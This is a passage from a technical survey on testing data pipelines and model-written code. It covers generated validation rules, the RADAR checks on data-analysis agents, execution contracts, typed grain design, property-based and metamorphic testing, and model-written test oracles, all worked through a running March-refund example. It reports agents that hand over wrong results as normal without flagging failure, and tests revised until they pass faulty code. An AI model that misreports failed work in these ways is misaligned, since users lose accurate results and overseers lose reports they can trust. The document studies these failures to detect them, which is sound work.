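That step makes sense for PrismaDV, which is meant to protect a working program from bad data, but it is unhelpful when the program may be wrong. A model that reads candidate B might produce the rule that each order has at most one refund, because the code assumes this. The shop's data violate the rule, which is the warning the tester needs, but PrismaDV would treat the data as good and delete the rule. A tester who wants to check new code this way should keep the violated rules and read them.

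#### How much the generated rules add

Gargouri and Reza (2026), in *A Multi-Layer Testing Framework for Automated Data Quality Assurance*, measured what model-written tests added to an existing set. Their pipeline produced tables about English football, covering 100 matches and 20 teams. They gave GPT-4.1-mini the column names, types and some sample rows, and it wrote 25 test items. All ran, but only nine added useful coverage. Four repeated existing tests, and 12 detected nothing extra.

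Gargouri and Reza then planted 16 faults in the data, such as duplicate identifiers, missing team names and invalid match statuses. The original hand-written tests caught seven. Those tests and the model's tests together caught all 16, as did a longer set of hand-written tests. Ten repetitions, five of them with newly generated tests, gave the same result.

Both extended sets reached the maximum, so the experiment can't show which is better. It also used the same faults to decide which generated tests were useful, so some of the 12 "low-value" tests might catch faults that weren't planted. None of the 16 planted faults was an aggregation error, so the experiment provides no evidence of how well generated tests would work on candidate B.

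The pipeline also copied its finished tables from one database, DuckDB, to another, Snowflake. Gargouri and Reza compared the row counts, blanks and checksums (short codes computed from the contents) of the originals and the copies, and all three tables matched. This confirms that the copying worked. B's 220 would have passed this check too, because it only compares a copy with its original.

### Checking each step while the program runs

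All these rules apply to tables that already exist. Software can intervene earlier when the work is done by an *agent*, a model that carries out a task in several steps and receives the result of each. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) first measured how often an agent fails without reporting it. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that already reviews its plans and results, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks from three benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those (69.8%) it had delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure.

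Their own system, RADAR, restricts the agent to eight *typed operators*, each with a fixed set of arguments. To run SQL, for example, the agent submits a Query that names its input tables and its result. Another operator, Probe, lists a column's values with their frequencies, range and share of blanks. RADAR records the inputs and results of every operation, including row counts, and checks each new query against these records before running it.

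One of its checks concerns filter values. Suppose a query keeps only rows in which the country is "United States", but the values seen so far are "USA" and "Canada". If they came from a preview of the first few rows, "United States" could still appear further down, and refusing the query would risk a false reject. RADAR therefore refuses it only after seeing every value in the column. If *L* is the list that Probe returned for a text column, *d* the number of distinct non-blank values in that column, and *τ* the maximum number of values that RADAR will list, the list is complete when

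0 < *d* ≤ *τ* and |*L*| = |set(*L*)| = *d*.

A list of a column's values is complete if the column has at least one value but not too many to list, and the list contains each of the *d* values exactly once. If "United States" is missing from a complete list, RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the values that do exist. If the list is incomplete, RADAR skips this check.

Another check blocks joins without a key. One task required two top-five rankings side by side. DS-STAR joined them without specifying which rows belonged together, which produced a well-formed table of all 25 combinations. RADAR rejects such a join between multi-row tables unless the agent supplies a pairing condition or specifies that the output should contain every combination. On this task, the rejection led the agent to pair the entries by rank.

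When the evidence is weaker, RADAR runs the query and adds a warning. If a filter or join returns no rows, it reports the relevant values and keys and lets the agent decide, because an empty result can be correct. In another task, DS-STAR lost a year of data in an inner join, an error similar to candidate C's missing customer. With RADAR, the recorded output of the agent's inspection showed the gap, and the agent repaired it.

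Candidate B would probably pass, because its join has a proper key, the order number, even though that key matches more than once. The agent might notice in the records that there are three rows before the join and four after it, but Yan and colleagues describe no rule that compares the two counts.

| Result on 1,054 tasks | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
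| Silent errors as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| – wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |
| – wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |

Silent errors fell by 28.6%. Transformation errors fell most, as expected, because the rules cover joins and intermediate results. Errors of scope or selection remained the most common kind and hardly changed. For example, a filter for the wrong year uses a real value from a real column, so nothing in the records shows that it is wrong. Selection was also the main source of silent errors in Necula's Eurostat experiment.

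Yan and colleagues also switched off parts of RADAR. Removing the checks, warnings and automatic repairs raised the number of silent errors from 289 to 377. Removing only the initial search for relevant source data raised it to 409, slightly above DS-STAR's figure. The checks evidently can't compensate for an agent that starts with poor information. The audit covered only tasks that scored zero, so the true number of silent errors, including partly wrong answers, may be higher for both systems.

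#### Auditing the computation behind an answer

The record of an agent's steps is also useful after the run, because a wrong computation can produce a correct answer, as candidate D does when there are no refunds. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) calls the recorded computation a *trace* and requires that a reviewer can rerun it and get the same result, that it uses tables and columns that exist, that its operations match the request, and that the final answer follows from it.

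To make this easier to check, the model writes an *execution contract* before the query. It lists the tables, join keys, filters, grouping and measure the model intends to use. A contract for the March request would include the refunds table. D's query never reads that table, so it would fail a comparison with the contract even when its output was right.

Dutta and Moharir then calculated what share of correct answers had an invalid trace:

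*N*(correct answer, invalid trace) / *N*(correct answer).

They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark for turning questions into SQL.

| Instruction to the model | Correct answers | With an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query directly | 20 | 11 | 55.0% |
| Summarise the operations first | 22 | 13 | 59.1% |
| Write a contract first | 24 | 11 | 45.8% |

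The contract gave the lowest share, but with so few correct answers the difference could easily be due to chance. The validator compared each trace with one based on the benchmark's reference query, so it may also have rejected some correct queries that computed the answer differently. A tester without a reference query can only compare the model's query with its contract. If the model left refunds out of the contract, the two will still agree.

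### Making the errors impossible to write

Karayannidis argues that detecting errors depends too much on luck, since it works only when the data contain a case that triggers the error and somebody has written the right check. Karayannidis instead proposes building pipelines from typed operations that rule out mistakes in the level of detail before any data arrive.

Each table in such a design has a declared grain, the smallest set of columns that identifies a row. Software can calculate how every operation changes it. Grouping a table makes the grouping columns its new grain. Joining tables with grains *G*₁ and *G*₂ on the key *J* gives

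*G*₁ ∪ (*G*₂ − *J*).

The shop's orders have the grain {order}. An order can have several refunds, so the refunds need a finer grain, such as {order, refund date}. Candidate B joins the two directly on the order number, which gives the result the grain {order, refund date}, so an order can appear in several rows. Candidate A first groups the refunds by order, which changes their grain to {order}, so the join keeps one row per order.

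Under Karayannidis's definition, a pipeline is grain-correct if its final grain equals the one declared for the output. This test alone doesn't catch B, because B ends by grouping by customer, which produces the required grain, {customer}. Any protection has to come from the rules for joins. The default join operations require the main table to be at least as detailed as the table it draws on, so that each row finds at most one match. Orders are less detailed than refunds, so the designer must either group the refunds first or choose a different operation that allows rows to multiply. Under the published rules, a designer who chooses the second option and then sums the order amounts by customer will get the right grain but the wrong revenue. The join rules make B's mistake harder to make by accident, but they still allow it.

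The outputs of C and D also have the grain {customer}, so to catch them, somebody has to specify that every customer must appear and that revenue must account for refunds. Karayannidis allows for such business rules and acknowledges that the guarantee holds only relative to the declared specification. The version now in use still checks rules that depend on the data by running queries on it.

The method can also fail when a declaration is wrong. Someone who believes that each order has at most one refund would declare the grain of the refunds table as {order}, and the default join would then accept B. The method provides for queries that check whether incoming tables meet the declared conditions. One of these, the same uniqueness check as before but applied to the refunds table instead of the joined one, would find two refunds on order 101.

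One of Karayannidis's own examples shows why the declaration must be right. A supplier resends an order's complete list of items whenever the order changes, so a deleted item is missing from the new list. A pipeline that keeps the latest record of each item never removes the deleted one. Experienced engineers made this mistake, and so did Claude Opus 4.8 when it received the same written specification and schemas. Declaring each file to be a new version of the whole order prevents the mistake, but the type checker also accepts declaring it to be a series of events, which doesn't.

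Tools such as Great Expectations and Deequ can test whether values are unique, so they can catch the repeated order numbers in B's joined table. Karayannidis therefore overstates the case in claiming that such tools can't express fan traps at all. But they can't infer that the order numbers should be unique at that point. Typed design can infer this from the declarations, and it can flag a risky join even when the available data contain no order with two refunds. It is still unknown how many errors typed design prevents in practice. Karayannidis has planned a comparison on five production pipelines, built with and without the method, but had no results to report in August 2026.

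## Testing properties that every correct program must have

Checks on the shop's own data can't distinguish candidates A and B when no order has more than one refund, but the tester can make up tables for which the two programs would give different outputs. Nobody knows the right output for a made-up table either, so the tester states a *property*, something that must be true of the output of every correct program.

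### Searching for a counterexample

In *property-based testing*, the tester writes the property as code, along with a generator of random inputs. A framework then runs the program on one input after another until the property fails or the framework reaches its limit. Claessen and Hughes made the method popular in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for Haskell. Hypothesis is its best-known counterpart for Python.

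*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a faulty sorting function. The function takes the first element as a pivot, sorts the smaller and larger elements separately, and joins the pieces.

```python
def qsort(xs):
    if not xs:
        return []
    p = xs[0]
    return (qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x < p]) + [p]
            + qsort([x for x in xs[1:] if x > p]))

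@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert is_sorted(ys) and same_multiset(xs, ys)
```

The `@given` line makes Hypothesis generate lists of whole numbers. The last line checks that the output is in ascending order and contains the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. The tester doesn't have to sort anything in advance. The function loses any other elements equal to the pivot because they are neither smaller nor larger than it. For example, it turns 7, 3, 7, −2 into −2, 3, 7, which fails the second condition.

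Hypothesis then *shrinks* the failing input by trying simpler versions, for example with elements deleted or numbers moved towards zero, and keeping those that still fail. Here it could get down to the list 0, 0, for which the function returns a single 0. The problem with duplicates is much easier to see in that list than in a random list of thirty numbers.

The framework searches for a valid input *x* for which the property *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) is false, where *f* is the program. If every correct program satisfies *P* on all valid inputs, one such *x* proves the program wrong. Finding none is only weak evidence that the program is correct, because the inputs that expose a fault may be rare, or a wrong program may satisfy *P* on every valid input.

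### Relations between two runs

Some properties link two or more runs of the same program. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives the general form of such a *metamorphic relation*. If two inputs are related in a given way, their outputs must be related in a given way too:

*R*ᵢₙ(*x*, *x′*) ⇒ *R*ₒᵤₜ(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x′*)).

The standard example is sin(π − *x*) = sin *x*. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to the required accuracy, but can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compare the results, allowing for rounding. A program that treats its input as degrees instead of radians returns about 0.0215 and 0.0333, so it fails. A program that wrongly returns 2 sin *x* passes for every *x*.

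Most properties of code follow a few patterns. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) gave a model a list of these patterns, including round trips, idempotence (doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once) and comparison with a simpler implementation. Tests based on any of these patterns will miss some wrong programs.

| Pattern | Property | A wrong program that passes |
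|---|---|---|
| Round trip | decode(encode(*x*)) = *x* | Both functions return their input unchanged |
| Idempotence | clean(clean(*x*)) = clean(*x*) | `clean` always returns an empty list |
| Order doesn't matter | total(shuffled *x*) = total(*x*) | `total` counts the items |
| Nothing lost | set(sort(*x*)) = set(*x*) | The faulty `qsort` |
| Simple version agrees | fast(*x*) = simple(*x*) | Both versions misread the request |

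The fourth property comes from the list Maaz and colleagues used. A set ignores repetitions, so this property can't detect lost duplicates, but the comparison in Jing and colleagues' test can.

To test a data transformation, the tester changes the input in ways that have an obvious effect on the output. If the shop splits its customers into two groups and runs the program on each, the two outputs together must equal the original one. Removing the April order must not change the output. Copying every order, along with its refunds, must double every revenue figure, but only if the copies get new order numbers. Otherwise two orders are numbered 101, each is matched with all four refunds, and candidate A reports 180 for customer 1 instead of 240. The test would then reject a correct program because of data the shop would never have.

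#### Two relations for the March report

The first relation is that splitting a refund into smaller refunds with the same total must not change the output. If the tester replaces one refund of 30 on order 101 with refunds of 20 and 10, A still reports 120 for customer 1, but B's result changes from 120 to 220. The tester can therefore reject B without knowing that 120 is right.

The second relation is that adding a refund to a March order must lower that customer's revenue by the amount of the refund. If the tester adds a refund of 5 to order 102, A's result falls from 120 to 115, but D fails because its result stays at 150. B passes this time, going from 220 to 215, because order 102 had no refund before. If the tester had added the refund to order 101 instead, B's result would have risen from 220 to 315, violating the relation. The same relation can therefore catch or miss a fault depending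 on the input.

Candidate C satisfies both relations but is wrong. A program that works like A but doesn't filter by date also satisfies both, and it reports 120 for customer 2 instead of 80. The two relations only concern refunds, so catching these programs requires other relations.

| Change to the input | Required effect | A | B | C | D | A without date filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the refund of 30 into 20 and 10 | None | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
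| Add a refund of 5 to order 102 | Customer 1 falls by 5 | pass | pass | pass | **fail** | pass |
| Add a customer without orders | One new row, with 0 | pass | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| Add an April order | None | pass | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |

A program that wrongly added 20% tax to every order would pass all four relations. A fifth relation, that a new March order must raise revenue by its amount, would catch the error. Together, the five relations nearly define the whole calculation, because a tester could start with an empty shop and add customers, orders and refunds one at a time. Each added relation can catch more errors, but it is also another chance to misread the request. For example, a rule that refunds paid in April leave March revenue unchanged would reject candidate A.

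### Generating the inputs

Random generation takes the least effort, but it can miss faults that few inputs expose. If a share *q* of the generated inputs exposes a fault, the probability that *n* independent inputs all miss it is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. With 200 inputs, this is 13% for a fault that one input in a hundred exposes, and 82% for one in a thousand. Faults are even harder to expose when they depend on how rows in different tables refer to each other. A generator that fills the refunds table with arbitrary order numbers will hardly ever produce a refund on an existing order, or two refunds on the same order. It should pick the order numbers from the orders it has just generated.

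Besides generating random inputs, Hypothesis deliberately repeats values and tries constants from the program's code, according to *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines* (Keefer, 2026). Keefer, who works for the testing company Antithesis, shows a test that fails only when three neighbouring numbers in a list are equal. Independent random integers would rarely produce such a list, but Hypothesis found one and shrank it to 0, 0, 0.

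Another method starts from realistic examples. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which extends the test sets of coding benchmarks. It shows ChatGPT a known correct solution and some sample inputs, asks for more inputs, and uses these as seeds for *type-aware mutation*. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) describes the loop:

1. Pick an input at random from the pool of seeds.
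2. Look at its data type and make one change that suits the type.
3. Add the new inputs to the pool, and repeat until there are enough.

A mutation might alter a number or shuffle a list. EvalPlus replaces a true-or-false value with a random one, and mutates a tuple or set as a list, then converts it back. *VeriScale* (2026) gives each type its own permitted changes, each with a probability, so a mutated input always keeps its type. EvalPlus compares a candidate's outputs with those of the known solution. A tester without a known solution can use the same inputs and check a property instead.

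A mutation can preserve an input's type but not its meaning. For example, changing a refund's order number from 101 to 99 leaves a valid number but refers to an order that doesn't exist. If a correct program crashes on this input, the crash is a false reject, unless the request covers such cases. Mutated inputs also tend to resemble their seeds, and a model that writes both the code and the seeds may overlook the same case in both. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) warns that a model's code may look better on inputs from the same model than on inputs from another, so its experiments take their seeds from the benchmarks. Where no test inputs exist, it suggests greybox fuzzing as one alternative, a slower search that keeps mutated inputs if they reach new parts of the program.

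Other tools search more systematically. Miller and Momigliano, in *Property Based Testing by Elaborating Proof Outlines*, mention exhaustive generation, which tries every input up to a certain size, and narrowing, which leaves parts of an input open until the program needs them. Exhaustive generation would soon try an order with two refunds, but it would not soon reach a fault that appears only after a thousand rows. Symbolic execution runs the program with unknowns instead of values and uses a solver to find inputs for each path through the code. If a program treats refunds above 5,000 differently, the solver can produce such a refund directly. But symbolic execution can only follow conditions that are in the code, and Candidate D has no code for refunds, so none of its paths depends on them.

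Small hand-built tables, such as the one for March, are easy to read and let their author combine awkward cases on purpose, but they contain only the cases the author thought of.

The agents in Jing and colleagues' benchmark almost never caught two bugs. One appears only when a configuration file splits the same table into three or more interleaved sections, which random search seldom produces. The other appears on most inputs once a test passes a two-way dictionary to a certain function, but the agents rarely tried that. Trying more random inputs might expose the first bug, but it wouldn't help with the second unless somebody wrote a test that passes such a dictionary.

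### What happens when models write the properties

In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote correct tests for only 21% of the properties in the documentation of Python libraries. Later systems, which run and revise their tests, do much better.

#### Bugs in existing libraries

Maaz and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a Python module, proposes properties, tests them with Hypothesis and examines each failure before reporting a bug. Running it on 933 modules from 100 packages produced 984 reports and cost $5,474.

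Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports and judged 56% valid, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 70%. They considered 32% worth sending to the maintainers. The sample came from the top 80% of reports as ranked by the model, so the share of valid reports among all 984 may be lower. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Of the 21 reports that the model gave full marks under a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid.

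One property the agent tested was that samples from the Wald distribution, which describes positive quantities, are never negative. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative samples because of rounding, and its maintainers accepted a fix. Two other properties were not ones the code was meant to have. The agent expected Easter to fall on a Sunday and found a date function that returned other days for the Julian calendar, but the maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendar systems differ. The agent also expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like the Python dictionary it is based on, which its maintainer had never intended.

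The share of alarms that are false doesn't carry over directly from established libraries to newly generated code, because established libraries contain few bugs. Suppose that a set of properties catches half of all faulty functions and wrongly rejects 1% of correct ones. If 1% of the functions are faulty, only about a third of the alarms are real. If a quarter are faulty, as may well be true of a model's first attempts at hard problems, 94% of the alarms are real.

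The agent should also be instructed to take the properties from the user's request. Maaz and colleagues told their agent to test only properties supported by the code's comments, its documentation or the way other code uses it, but when the code is newly generated, the same model may have written all of these.

#### Planted bugs

Jing and colleagues measured how many bugs such tests miss. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and gave agents the documentation but no hint of what was wrong. A test counted as finding a bug if it failed with the bug in place and passed once the bug was removed. If a test failed both times because its property was invalid, it received no credit and no penalty, so the main score measures missed bugs but not false alarms.

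When asked for property tests, the nine models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of the bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, and the newer Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. When asked only for a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39.3%, mainly because it stopped after exposing one bug. Telling it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation made nearly all of the difference, and a list of property patterns added almost nothing. Two of the weaker models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, found fewer bugs with the property instructions than without them.

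#### Generated programs

In *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?*, Holloway, Wang and colleagues applied model-written properties to short Python exercises. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the generated programs that passed the exercises' unit tests failed at least one property test. A manual audit traced 26% of the failures to bugs in the benchmarks' reference solutions. A mistaken property can also cause a failure, so the failure rates are not bug rates.

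A model can also leave out a requirement when it extracts properties. *From Prompts to Properties* (2025), which tested programs by the older models StarCoder and CodeLlama, found that 9–13% of the constraints were missing from the extracted properties. The tests don't flag a missing constraint, so D passes if nobody turns the words "refunds deducted" into a property.

Most of this evidence concerns functions and libraries, not joins between tables. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes MRSQLGen, a system for SQL that rewords a question and compares the results of the queries a model writes for each version. If "revenue after refunds" and "sales minus refunds" give different totals, at least one query is wrong, but both queries may still contain B's join even if the totals match. This relation tests how the model responds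 to wording, while the relations in the March example test how one program responds to data.

### Easier to write, and easier to satisfy

Testing properties is useful because checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. A model has to do the whole calculation to write the expected revenue for a made-up table, but it can write the second relation using only the fact that refunds reduce revenue.

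He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback*, tested DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B on 100 programming-contest problems. The model solved only 63 of them, but for 87 it wrote a valid property that distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. On the 34 hardest problems, it solved 11 and wrote such a property for 26.

Failures in Jing and colleagues' benchmark fit the same explanation. Without the property instructions, the agents wrote ordinary tests with expected values. In a sample of the failures, 59% came from a wrong expected value and 32% from too few hand-picked inputs. With property tests, the main problem was finding the right inputs. In 31% of the sampled failures, the test discarded the inputs that would have exposed the bug, and in another 31% the generator's range was too narrow. The samples had only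 20 failures per combination of model and instructions, and the researchers had chosen bugs that property tests could find.

He and colleagues also found evidence for the opposite concern, that properties are too easy to satisfy. They inserted model-written properties into generated programs as assertions, which stop a program when a condition is false. The share of programs that ran but gave wrong answers fell from 25.3% to 12.6%, so the properties exposed only about half of these silent errors. The share of correct programs stayed at 64.4%, so there was no sign that the assertions rejected correct programs. But He and colleagues had first discarded every property that contradicted the worked examples supplied with the problems. A tester who has no correct outputs can't do this, and should expect more invalid properties.

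When one model writes both the program and its properties, it may make the same error in both, and the tests would then miss it. He et al. had two other models write the properties instead, and the share of problems solved after repair changed little, from 76.5% with the original model to 74.9% and 76.1%. This suggests that shared errors did limited harm, but both replacements were weaker at programming than the original model, which could have offset any benefit of their independence.

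*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that people usually guess metamorphic relations or extract them from existing material, so the relations may be wrong. Optimisation is a rare exception because mathematical theory supplies relations with proofs. For example, giving a factory more machine hours can't reduce its maximum profit, provided that it may leave the extra hours unused. Even proven relations miss some kinds of error, so the study uses *mutation analysis*, which involves planting faults and counting how many the tests catch.

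The shop can do the same without a reference output. Suppose its tester has only the first three relations from the table. If the tester deletes the date filter from candidate A, all three relations still hold, which shows that the set needs a relation about dates. Planted faults are less useful for requirements the candidate never implemented. Candidate D has no refund code to break, so altering its existing code is unlikely to reveal that a relation about refunds is missing.

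## Tests written by a model from the request

Many outputs can usually satisfy a property, whereas a *generated test* specifies the exact output for a particular input. A model reads the request, chooses the input and predicts what a correct program should return. Ordinary software then runs the candidate on that input and compares its output with the prediction. A generated test looks like a hand-written one, but its expected output is the model's prediction and may be wrong.

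For the March request, a model might invent a customer with one order of 60 on 15 March and a refund of 10 on 20 March. It calculates the expected revenue as 60 − 10 = 50. Candidates A, B and C return 50 and pass. Candidate D does not subtract the refund, so it returns 60 and fails.

### Wrong expected outputs and missed faults

Suppose the model instead dates the refund 2 April and assumes that an April refund doesn't count against March. It writes 60 as the expected output, but the correct figure is still 50 because the request requires refunds to be deducted in the month of the order. The test accepts D, which is wrong, and rejects A, B and C because they return 50, even though one of them is the only correct program.

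The test with the March refund has a correct expected output but misses the faults in B and C. B goes wrong only when an order has several refunds, and C only when a customer has no orders. Replacing the refund of 10 with two refunds of 5 would expose the fault in B, which would then return 55 + 55 = 110.

Researchers judge a test by running it on a faulty program and on a corrected version. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) calls a test *effective* if only the faulty program fails it, and *misguided* if only the corrected program fails it. The table applies these labels to an order of 60, with B as the faulty program and A as the corrected one.

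| Refunds in the test | Expected revenue | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 | 50 | pass | pass | Misses the fault |
| Two of 5 | 50 | pass | **fail** | Effective |
| Two of 5 | 110 | **fail** | pass | Misguided |
| Two of 5 | 60 | **fail** | **fail** | Invalid |

A tester who has only the candidate code can't tell whether a test result reflects the code or a flaw in the test. The code may pass because the test is misguided or misses the fault, and it may fail because the test is invalid. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers must separately measure whether generated oracles are correct and how well they catch faults.

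Tests written by a model are more often wrong in the expected output than in the input. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano write tests for seven benchmarks and examined the incorrect ones by hand. On every benchmark, about 80% or more of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had an invalid input. This count excludes correct tests that fail to detect a fault in the code.

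When a program has to pass every test, even a small error rate in the expected outputs can make a correct program likely to fail. If each expected output is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a correct program passes *n* tests with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 20, that is 36%. The main experiment by Huang and colleagues used 20 inputs per task. On the short Python exercises of HumanEval, GPT-4.1-nano predicted 72% of the outputs correctly but got every output right on only 16% of the tasks. If the errors were independent, almost every task would have had at least one, so they must cluster in certain tasks.

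Their own system has a model write a separate implementation, compares the predicted outputs with its results, and revises the predictions that disagree. With GPT-4.1-mini, this raised the share of correct predictions on harder contest problems to 57.7%, from 46.3% for an earlier system. The separate implementation can also be wrong. If it contains B's join, the system may wrongly change an expected output from 50 to 110.

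### Whether the test writer sees the code

A model that is shown the candidate code can write tests that call it correctly and cover the cases it distinguishes. But the model may also work out the expected output by tracing the code. Given candidate B, for example, it could trace the join and write 110 as the expected output for the order with two refunds.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three Python benchmarks, HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. For each task, the researchers considered only solutions that ran, gave wrong outputs and failed no more than half of the benchmark's tests, then chose the one with the fewest failures. The faults in these solutions were therefore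 hard to find, so detection rates would probably be higher for a model's ordinary mistakes.

The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when it wrote them from the task description in a new conversation. All five models did better in the new conversation, by 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points.

In a further comparison, every test writer started a new conversation, but some also received the code. Adding the code to the description lowered the detection rate by 13.2 points on average. Tests based on both had a detection rate only 1.9 points higher than tests based on the code alone. On the MBPP tasks, even tests based on deliberately vague descriptions without code had detection rates 10.6 to 14.0 points higher than tests based on the full description and the code.

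Different prompts didn't help while the model could still see the code. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarise the code first, reason step by step, or question and revise their first set of tests. With all three methods, fault detection was 13.4 to 15.5 points lower than with the description alone. The self-questioning method led Claude Haiku 4.5 to write 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but the larger set caught fewer faults. Tests written without the code detected faulty behaviour more often than the others, even though they often triggered it less, which suggests that their expected outputs were better.

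#### Real bugs in Java libraries

Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in 318 methods with real bugs from Java projects. They tested 11 models, running two of them with and without reasoning, and varied the information they gave each model.

| What the test writer saw | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and a description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
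| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Neither | 1.62% | 2.52% |

Most of the remaining tests missed the bug, failed on both versions or didn't compile. The fixed code isn't available in practice, but comparing against it shows how much the bug itself changes the tests. Models that wrote more effective tests from fixed code also tended to write more misguided ones from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two counts.

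A model wrote the descriptions by reading the buggy code and describing what each method was probably meant to do. Replacing the code with this description raised the average number of methods with at least one effective test from 45 to 73, while placing the description next to the code made little difference. A user's request should be a safer basis for tests, because it existed before the code and can't have inherited its bugs.

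The effect is also visible in the probabilities that models assign to tests. For a test *T* made up of the tokens *t*₁, *t*₂, … and the code *C*, Zhao and colleagues calculated the average log probability per token:

*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/|*T*|) Σ*ᵢ* log *P*(*tᵢ* | *C*, *t*₁, …, *tᵢ*₋₁).

With DeepSeek-V3, misguided tests had an average log-probability per token of −1.21 given the buggy code and −1.31 given the fixed code. Over a test of 50 tokens, this difference of 0.10 per token makes a misguided test *e*⁵, or about 150, times as likely given the buggy code as given the fixed code.

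Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, seem to contradict these results. They gave two older models an input known to expose a bug and asked for the missing assertion. Accuracy was 41% without the code and 54% when the models saw the whole buggy class. But the models had no request to work from, and about half of their answers compiled without the code, compared with 76% when they saw the class. Dividing accuracy by the compilation rate puts accuracy among the answers that compiled at about 83% without the code and 70% with the class. The answers that compiled without the code may have been the easier ones, so this comparison is only suggestive, but seeing the class seems to have helped the models mainly to write valid Java. A tester can provide much of that help by giving the model the function's name and the form of its input and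 output.

#### Revising a test until it passes

Many tools give a model the current code and have it revise each test until the test passes. This makes sense if the code is correct, but if the code has a fault, every accepted test either misses the fault or requires the faulty behavior.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* examines what happens to such tests over time. The researchers planted faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had up to six turns to write a passing test for each faulty change. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests were misguided and 2.4% to 4.8% were effective. The effective tests all still failed after the last turn. The researchers kept such tests, but the usual tools would have discarded them.

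In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test required that error. Anyone who later repaired the code would see the test fail and might think the repair had broken something. Between 83% and 91% of the misguided tests still required the faulty behavior at the end of the project history the researchers followed.

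### How much the request has to specify

Hiding the code doesn't help with cases that the request leaves open. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had Claude models write small functions from short descriptions that left out some rules for unusual inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing the code. The researchers varied what it received and counted how many of 30 faulty programs its tests caught.

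| What the test writer received | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|
| The ticket | 0 |
| The ticket, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The ticket, with an instruction to plan the cases first | 2 |
| The ticket, with an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The ticket and the full rules as a paragraph | 27 |
| The ticket and the full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 |

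The tests had an advantage that the word "grounding" in the title doesn't fully convey, because they drew on rules that the code writers never saw in full. A user who knows such rules should give them to both the code writer and the test writer, since a model can't reliably recover them from the ticket. Rules that the model derived from the ticket alone provided only part of the benefit, because they mostly restated the normal case.

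Without the rules, the test writer also invented requirements. One function converted positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names. Three separately generated test sets required an error for the input 0, although the specification did not cover 0 and the reference program returned an empty string. On three tasks of this kind, tests based on the ticket rejected correct code in 33% of checks, while tests based on the rules never did.

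Even with a rule to test, a model may choose an input that doesn't expose the fault. One rule required a chunk size of at least 1, and the model tested it with 0. The faulty program rejected 0 but mishandled −1, so it passed the test. For the March request, a model could also turn "refunds deducted" into a test with one refund and fail to catch candidate B.

#### Requirements for real bugs

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) used ten real bugs from Lang, a library of Java utilities, to test oracles that models wrote from requirements in ordinary business language. They compared the buggy and fixed versions to work out the intended behaviour and described it in words. They then gave five models this description and the method's signature, but no code or examples. Each model wrote a small program to compute the expected outputs, so the oracle was in effect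 a second implementation of the method.

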